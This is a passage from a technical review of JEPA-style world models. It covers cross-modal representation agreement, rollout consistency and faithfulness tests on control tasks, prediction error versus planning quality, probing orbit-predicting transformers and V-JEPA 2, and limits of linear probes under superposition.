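They trained text encoders of the same size on the same captions and compared them with DINOv2, an existing image encoder. One score is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that the two representations have in common, where chance is 0.01. Another is how often the correct caption ranks first among 1,000 after a rotation fitted on about 1,000 matched pairs. The last column estimates how much of the text representation depends on the scene rather than the wording.

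| Text training | Shared neighbours | Correct caption first | Share explained by the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, good views | 0.232 | 24.6% | 0.80 |
| JEPA, bad views | 0.132 | 13.3% | 0.66 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.122 | 11.8% | 0.61 |

Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph in a row raised its scores only to 0.132 and 13.7%. Both models had access to the same pairs, so the good-view JEPA's advantage comes mainly from how training uses the captions.

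On a larger collection of texts about web images, the good-view JEPA reached a neighbour score of 0.109 on a separate benchmark after 21.6 million training samples. Next-token prediction reached 0.111 after 900 million, 42 times as many. Each good-view sample contains three texts, so the ratio is only 14 if we count text tokens. Balestriero and LeCun did not score earlier versions of that next-token model, which may have reached the same level sooner. Comparing the methods at equal sample counts avoids this problem. With a smaller encoder and 21.6 million samples each, the good-view JEPA scored 0.108 and next-token prediction scored 0.071.

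After 900 million samples, the good-view JEPA scored 0.184, higher than the 0.154 scored by Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times its size. But an image captioner had written two of the three texts for each image, so the captions carried information from image–text training. A good-view JEPA scored 0.107 with the captioner's texts, but 0.060 when the views were an image's original web text and a paraphrase made without seeing the image. The comparison with next-token prediction is fairer than the one with Qwen because both objectives used the same texts.

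All these scores are far below the theorem's perfect agreement. A score of 0.184 means that, on average, the two models share fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, and DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs, which are bad views by the same definition.

The choice of training pairs affects which models agree with each other. Balestriero and LeCun trained one image JEPA on different frames of the same video clip and another on crops of a single frame. The JEPA trained on frames agreed better with text encoders, but the one trained on crops agreed better with DINOv2, with a neighbour score of 0.144 compared with 0.132 for the JEPA trained on frames. Using DINOv2 as the reference for a correct representation would therefore favour the encoder that shares its training bias.

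## Measurements on trained world models: rollouts, planning, probes and interventions

The theorems about LeJEPA guarantee, at best, recovery of the true state up to a rotation or reflection. A fair test of a trained world model should therefore give the same result when the state is rotated. Many common tests meet this requirement, unlike tests of single coordinates.

### Reading a rotated state

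Suppose a cart on a track has position p and velocity v, both standardized, and an encoder has learned them with a rotation of 45 degrees:

r₁ = (p − v)/√2,  r₂ = (p + v)/√2.

As with the arm's rotated joint angles, distances are unchanged and a linear probe recovers both variables, with p = (r₁ + r₂)/√2 and v = (r₂ − r₁)/√2.

But we can't remove a variable by setting a single number to zero. For a cart at rest at p = 2, setting r₁ to zero changes the representation from (1.41, 1.41) to (0, 1.41), which stands for a cart at p = 1 with velocity 1. This edit changes both variables without removing either. To remove position alone, we have to subtract the representation's component along (1, 1)/√2, the direction of the probe's weights. In experiments on a rotated state, we should therefore look for directions and subspaces instead of trying to interpret single coordinates.

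If a representation recovers the latent state only up to a general linear map, a good probe does not guarantee a good steering vector. Suppose r₁ = p + v and r₂ = v, where p is position and v is velocity. Position is r₁ − r₂, so the probe's weights are (1, −1). But moving the representation by (1, −1) raises position by 2 and lowers velocity by 1. To raise position alone, we would have to move along (1, 0). The probe and steering directions would be the same if the map were a rotation.

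### What makes a world model faithful

A world model can encode the state perfectly and still predict its changes badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore define a faithful world model by two conditions. Write rₜ for the representation at time t, zₜ for the true state, aₜ for the action and P for the predictor. Once the encoder has seen enough frames:

1. P(rₜ, aₜ) = rₜ₊₁. Predicting the next representation gives the same result as letting the world move and encoding what the camera then shows.
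2. If two moments have the same representation, they have the same true state.

A constant encoder can satisfy the first condition but not the second. Recoding the representation with an invertible map and adjusting the predictor to match preserves faithfulness, just as it preserves a JEPA's zero loss. Faithfulness is therefore weaker than recovery up to a rotation. If a model lacks it, no invertible change of coordinates can fix the problem.

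Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures the first condition. The model starts from an encoded observation and predicts H steps ahead using recorded actions. LRC is the R² between the predicted representation and the one the encoder computes from the real observations at step H, so a faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. Nonlinear probes trained to recover each state variable test the second condition.

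They then built three faulty models of CartPole, a task in which a cart must swing a pole up and balance it. The planner used the true simulator, with noise added to either the dynamics or the encoder.

| Constructed model | Probes | Rollout consistency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state, noisy dynamics | Perfect, both linear and nonlinear | Falls with noise | Falls with it |
| Nonlinearly mixed state, noisy dynamics | Linear poor even without noise, nonlinear perfect | Falls with noise | Falls with it |
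| Noisy encoder, exact dynamics | Still good | Collapses | Can stay high |

Even perfect probes miss the fault in the first two rows because they don't test the predictor. The last row shows a limit of LRC. A small encoding error grows over a long rollout, but it probably does little damage to planning, because the planner encodes a new observation after every action. A low LRC can therefore come from the encoder, the predictor or both.

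### Three trained models on three tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three world models on Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher, training each on the simulator's true state and, separately, on images. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing observations and predicting rewards. TD-MPC2 predicts representations and rewards without reconstructing observations. LeWorldModel uses neither rewards nor reconstruction.

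With image inputs, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards even though their rollouts drifted from the encoded observations within a few steps. The probes usually recovered positions well, with errors 0 to 7% as large as those of a control trained on shuffled labels. Velocity errors were 3 to 22% as large as the control's, and were much larger with images than with true states.

To test whether missing velocities caused the drift, the researchers gave image-trained CartPole models the true velocities. The models received them only at the start of each rollout. The table shows LRC after ten steps, with the velocity error relative to the shuffled control in brackets.

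| Input | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel | LeWorldModel's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 97.4% (1.2%) | 100.0% (0.7%) | 757 |
| Three frames | 29.6% (11.5%) | 96.7% (10.2%) | 151 |
| Three frames and velocity | 80.8% (1.9%) | 99.6% (1.3%) | 178 |
| One frame | 27.7% (130.6%) | 79.4% (130.4%) | 171 |
| One frame and velocity | 79.5% (1.8%) | 99.3% (1.3%) | 195 |

Missing velocity explains much, but not all, of TD-MPC2's drift. DreamerV3 did not improve, perhaps because only the part that processes observations received the velocity directly. LeWorldModel's ten-step rollouts became nearly perfect, but its reward hardly rose. Swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps over which the researchers measured consistency, so good short rollouts may not be enough for planning the swing-up.

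LeWorldModel with one frame shows why the second condition is necessary. Its rollouts were fairly consistent even though the probe could not recover velocity at all. The rollouts also began when the cart and pole were almost still, so the missing velocity may have mattered less.

The paper concludes overall that none of the models solves its task through faithful dynamics. This fits the image-trained models better than it fits LeWorldModel trained on CartPole's true state, which had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps, a velocity error below 1% and a reward of 757. That model comes close to solving its task through faithful dynamics, at least on the states tested.

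### A badly learned state or badly learned dynamics

Comparing a model's drift when it receives true states with its drift when it receives images helps to separate badly learned dynamics from failure to identify the state. A model that receives the true state has little left to identify, so its drift mostly reflects badly learned dynamics. On CartPole, TD-MPC2's consistency fell to 83.4% after 30 steps even with true states. It fell much further with images, from which the model must also infer the state.

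Part of that difficulty remains even when no information is missing. In another CartPole experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state through a fixed invertible network of zero to three layers before the encoder received it. LeWorldModel solved the task with zero or one layer and failed with two or three, as both its consistency and reward declined. Because the mixing is invertible, an encoder that undoes it exists, but training did not find a representation accurate enough for planning. They used one mixing network per depth, so the depth at which the model fails may differ for other networks.

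TD-MPC2 can earn high rewards despite its inaccurate rollouts because it also learns a policy and a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. Its controller therefore plans only three steps ahead. The researchers removed these learned parts and planned with the frozen dynamics, using a probe to measure the distance to the goal state. With true states as input, the reward recovered to about 900 once the planner looked 20 to 50 steps ahead. With images, it levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, planning a single step ahead was enough, so even the image-trained model succeeded.

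In one large TD-MPC2 model trained jointly on 30 control tasks, the correlation between a task's reward and its LRC after 30 steps was −0.11, which is not distinguishable from zero. On several walking tasks the model earned almost the maximum reward with an LRC near zero, even though its input was the true state, so we can't infer accurate dynamics from a high reward. Better rollouts could still improve reward within a single task, because the correlation across tasks also reflects how hard each task is.

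These scores come from exploratory or mixed data, which might include states that each model's own controller rarely reaches. Consistency was usually the same or lower on data from those controllers. LeWorldModel on Reacher was the exception, since its LRC collapsed on random data but levelled off at about 70% on its own trajectories, whereas a faithful model would score well on both.

### Low prediction error and poor plans

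Average prediction error is an unreliable measure of how well a world model identifies the action that leads closest to the goal, which is what a planner needs. In an extreme case reported in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026), removing LeWorldModel's Gaussian regularizer collapsed the representation and lowered prediction error by four orders of magnitude, but planning got worse on every task.

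Most of their experiments concern models that have not collapsed. They restore a simulator to exactly the same state many times, try a different sequence of actions each time, and compare the predicted outcomes pⱼ with the encoded real outcomes rⱼ. If p̄ and r̄ are the averages over K sequences, the squared error splits exactly:

(1/K) Σ‖pⱼ − rⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − r̄‖² + (1/K) Σ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (rⱼ − r̄)‖².

The first term is the center error, which all the action sequences share. The second is the response error, which measures how badly the model predicts the differences between the sequences.

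Suppose pushing an object left leads to (−1, 0), pushing it right leads to (1, 0), and the goal is (1, 0). The planner chooses to push right because that outcome has the smaller squared distance to the goal.

| Predictions for left and right | Kind of error | Mean squared error | Costs of left and right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 5) and (1, 5) | Center only | 25 | 29 and 25 | Right |
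| (4, 0) and (6, 0) | Center only | 25 | 9 and 25 | Left |
| (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) | Response only | 1.21 | 0.81 and 1.21 | Left |

The model with the smallest error selects the wrong option, while one with about twenty times that error selects the right one. Center error can reverse the choice when it lies along the difference between the options, but it has no effect on the choice when it is perpendicular to that difference.

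Min and colleagues checked how often this matters in four other world models on four tasks, using 256 new starting states per task and 300 action sequences for each. Center error was the larger part of the error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, replacing the predicted responses with the true ones improved the ranking of actions more than correcting the center did, although it left more total error. No combination clearly favoured correcting the center. A separate experiment with LeWorldModel on Push-T and Reacher did favour it, so there is no general rule for which error to correct. The shares also depend on which actions are compared. With other sets of four sequences, response error was the larger part in 15 of 16 cases.

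Another of their tests shows which stage of planning goes wrong. The planner normally scores actions by the distance between the predicted representation and the goal's representation. They also computed this distance from the representation of the real outcome, which is equivalent to giving the planner a perfect predictor. For LeWorldModel, the rank correlation between this score and the true distance to the goal rose from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher and from 0.19 to 0.63 on Push-T. The predictor was therefore losing an ordering of the actions that the encoder had preserved.

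On the cube task, the correlation stayed near zero in all five models, even with real outcomes in place of predicted ones. The predictor can't be the main problem, because distances between the encoded images don't track the block's distance to its target. Recovering the state up to a rotation would not automatically solve this, since distances would also include the arm's pose. The tested action sequences came from the last round of LeWorldModel's search, when they may already be similar, so the cost could still be useful in earlier rounds.

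Training on the response error directly has not yet solved the problem. If the predicted difference between two actions points in the wrong direction, shrinking it lowers the squared loss. When the cosine between the predicted and true differences is 0.3, the loss is lowest if the prediction is 0.3 times as long as the true difference. On Push-T, ordinary fine-tuning cut the size of the predicted responses after 20 steps from 71% to 25% of the true size without clearly improving their direction. Over 72 fine-tuning runs, some objectives did improve the responses, but none of those tested with a planner reliably raised its success rate above that of a baseline with the same training budget.

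### Predicting orbits without recovering forces

Rollouts and planning test a model on the kind of prediction it was trained to make. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead test how a model learns new tasks. Their inductive-bias probe starts from a proposed state, such as the positions, velocities and masses of a sun and its planets. They create many small datasets whose labels are functions of that state, fine-tune the model on each, and compare its predictions on new inputs. If the model relies on the proposed state when learning these tasks, its predictions should match for inputs in the same state and usually differ for inputs in different states.

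With finitely many states, all that matters is which inputs share a state. The result therefore doesn't depend on how the states are coded, whereas a linear probe can succeed with one coding and fail with another.

A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, made predictions on new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. But when fine-tuned on functions of the Newtonian state, it often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. It also did poorly when fine-tuned to predict the gravitational force on planets in our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data.

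A search for a formula that fitted the model's force predictions across many solar systems returned a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the mass of one of the two bodies. The same search found the correct law every time for a model that received the true state.

This comparison is partly unfair because a model that sees only trajectories can't avoid some force errors across solar systems. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on that mass, and the simulation leaves out the pull between planets. Apart from a slight motion of the sun, the observations therefore contain almost no information about the planet's mass. This doesn't explain the force errors within our own solar system, where each planet's mass is fixed and the model could have learned it from the examples.

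Vafa and colleagues' results on the board game Othello suggest that the models use the set of legal next moves instead of the full state. About 90% of the models' top predictions were legal moves. When one model was fine-tuned to output the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. The models also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. One-step prediction permits such merging, as it did for the line of positions.

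### Force or ellipse

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply that the result of Vafa and colleagues depends on choices in the training setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own learned vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, which kept errors from growing in long predictions.

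They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use, on simulated orbits around a sun of fixed mass. The table gives the approximate R² of the best linear probes.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

It is easy to see why a short context favours force. For small time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

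xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + F(xₜ)Δt²,

where F is the force per unit mass. With only two positions available, the force is the one nonlinear quantity the network has to compute. With a hundred, it can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, which also averages out noise. The long-context model made the better long-range predictions, so choosing a model by its prediction error would favour the ellipse.

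The Keplerian and Newtonian solutions carry the same information when the sun's mass is fixed, because a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on that ellipse, and vice versa. Recovery up to an invertible map therefore would not distinguish the two solutions. The difference between them matters when a model has to deal with a new situation, such as a second sun. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based Newtonian model would do better there.

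The reply also doesn't settle the question behind the original test, because Liu and colleagues measured what a linear probe can decode from the network, while Vafa and colleagues measured how a network generalizes after fine-tuning. A model could encode the force and still not use it to learn a new task.

### Motion in V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2, a JEPA from Meta trained on large amounts of video, predicts the representations of hidden or future parts of a clip. Nobody knows the true state behind its training videos, but researchers can show it simple synthetic clips whose motion they control.

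*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* used 400 clips with eight directions of motion. A probe identified the direction of motion with 96% accuracy at layer 4 of the 24-layer encoder, and with 100% by layer 7. Information about the direction of motion was spread over a subspace covering 57% of the latent dimensions. Removing this subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random latent directions, one of four kinds of control in the study. The ratio was 54 in a larger version of the encoder, but 5.3 on real videos.

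An intervention like this can show that the information affects the measured outcome, which a probe alone can't. The evidence is weaker if the control removes random directions, because these may carry little of the encoder's activity and removing them can be a much smaller disturbance. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), which connects V-JEPA's features to a language model, includes a stricter control. Removing 24 dimensions related to speed lowered accuracy on new combinations of speeds from 98.9% to 65.7%, while removing a random 24-dimensional subspace with the same amount of activity lowered it only to 97.2%. A version trained without examples that isolate speed answered at chance whether or not the speed subspace was present, so a variable can be available without later parts of the system using it.

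*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines whether V-JEPA 2 organizes motion the way a physics simulator does, with a few variables that many computations share. Speed is readable from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the encoder. Direction became readable somewhat earlier in the other study, perhaps because telling eight directions apart is easier than estimating an angle.

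Direction was also encoded across multiple probe directions. Pushing the representation along a single probe direction left the decoded angle more than 80 degrees from its target, while pushing along all of them together brought it within half a degree. But this test only measures changes in what can be decoded, which are weaker evidence than changes in the model's own predictions.

A more informative experiment stopped attention heads in the middle layers from attending to nearby patches and measured three abilities. One was distinguishing possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing, where guessing would score 50%. Classifying still photographs served as a control.

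| Attention suppressed | R² for direction | Possible or impossible | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby in both, over a smaller range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Local attention is therefore important for motion but hardly matters for still images. The last two rows also suggest that judging events does not depend simply on the encoded direction, because the judgement was worse even when direction was mostly intact. Joseph and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the nearly perpendicular subspaces their probes found for the two tasks. That evidence is weaker, because a zero-mean Gaussian variable and its square are uncorrelated and can occupy perpendicular directions even though the variable determines its square.

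Other measurements differ on how concentrated this information is. Joseph and colleagues needed about 20 directions to account for the distinction between possible and impossible events. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) estimates two or three. It also moved the estimated probability of "impossible" to 0 or 1 with a single probe vector. Moving along a linear probe's weights raises that probe's own score by construction, so the more informative finding is that the same vector changed no judgements when added in layers 6 to 11. What the probes detect may also depend partly on the benchmark. On the harder IntPhys 2 videos, *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports probe scores at or below chance at every depth in all the models it tested.

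An ablation can improve a model's planning. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) describes a variant of LeWorldModel with additional training on actions and visual disturbances. On a task with two rooms, the study erased the directions along which the outcomes of candidate actions varied most. This made the variant's planning worse, and much more so than erasing random directions did. In the original LeWorldModel, erasing 20 of the directions with the most variation slightly improved planning, apparently because some of the largest differences between its predicted or encoded outcomes interfered with it.

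A sign error can also make an intervention appear to have no effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test in which a learned feature matched the true one with a weight of −0.82. The matching score ignores signs, as it should for a state known only up to sign, but the steering code pushed the feature in the wrong direction. The output was then clipped at zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0. Flipping the sign would have avoided this false negative.

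### Probes that fail on new combinations

All the probes so far work only if a fixed function can read the state from the representation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this condition can fail even when the representation is a linear function of the state. This can happen when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A network can store concepts this way if only a few are active at a time.

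A small example has three concepts, each between 0 and 1, in two dimensions:

y = (z₁ − z₃, z₂ − z₃).

At most two concepts are active at once, and the training data include the pairs (z₁, z₂) and (z₂, z₃) but never (z₁, z₃). Suppose a probe tests whether z₁ is above 0.5 by checking whether the first coordinate is above 0.5. This coordinate equals z₁ when z₃ is absent. When z₁ is absent, it equals −z₃, which is never positive. The probe is therefore always right on the training pairs.

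Now let z₁ = 0.8 and z₃ = 0.6. The representation is (0.2, −0.6), so the probe wrongly classifies z₁ as low. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the probe's accuracy on the new pair is 62.5%. The representation still determines both values, because no other combination of at most two active concepts produces the same point. A decoder given the three directions would recover both values by searching for the sparsest combination that produces the point.

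This search becomes more valuable as the number of concepts grows. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, compared with about 20,000 for linear recovery.

Sparse autoencoders, a popular attempt at such decoding, learn a large dictionary of directions and an encoder that describes each representation as a sum of a few of them. In simulations with up to 10,000 concepts, a search that used the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on new combinations. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw representation. Replacing their encoder with a separate search for each input did not help, because many of the learned directions were wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore blame the dictionary more than the encoder.

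An older method that alternates between searching and updating the dictionary reached 92% accuracy on new combinations with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it also failed to learn the dictionary. Sparse, varied data can make the directions identifiable in theory, but the available algorithms don't find them at scale.

The evidence for failure on new combinations comes only from synthetic data. On real language models, the tests used familiar combinations, and the three methods were within about a percentage point of one another on average. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested no world models. A model of a cart and pole has far more dimensions than it needs for five state variables, so superposition is unlikely to be the main concern. Superposition could matter more for a general video encoder, which must represent thousands of kinds of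 objects and events. A probe for motion in such an encoder should therefore be tested on combinations of object, background and movement missing from its training data.
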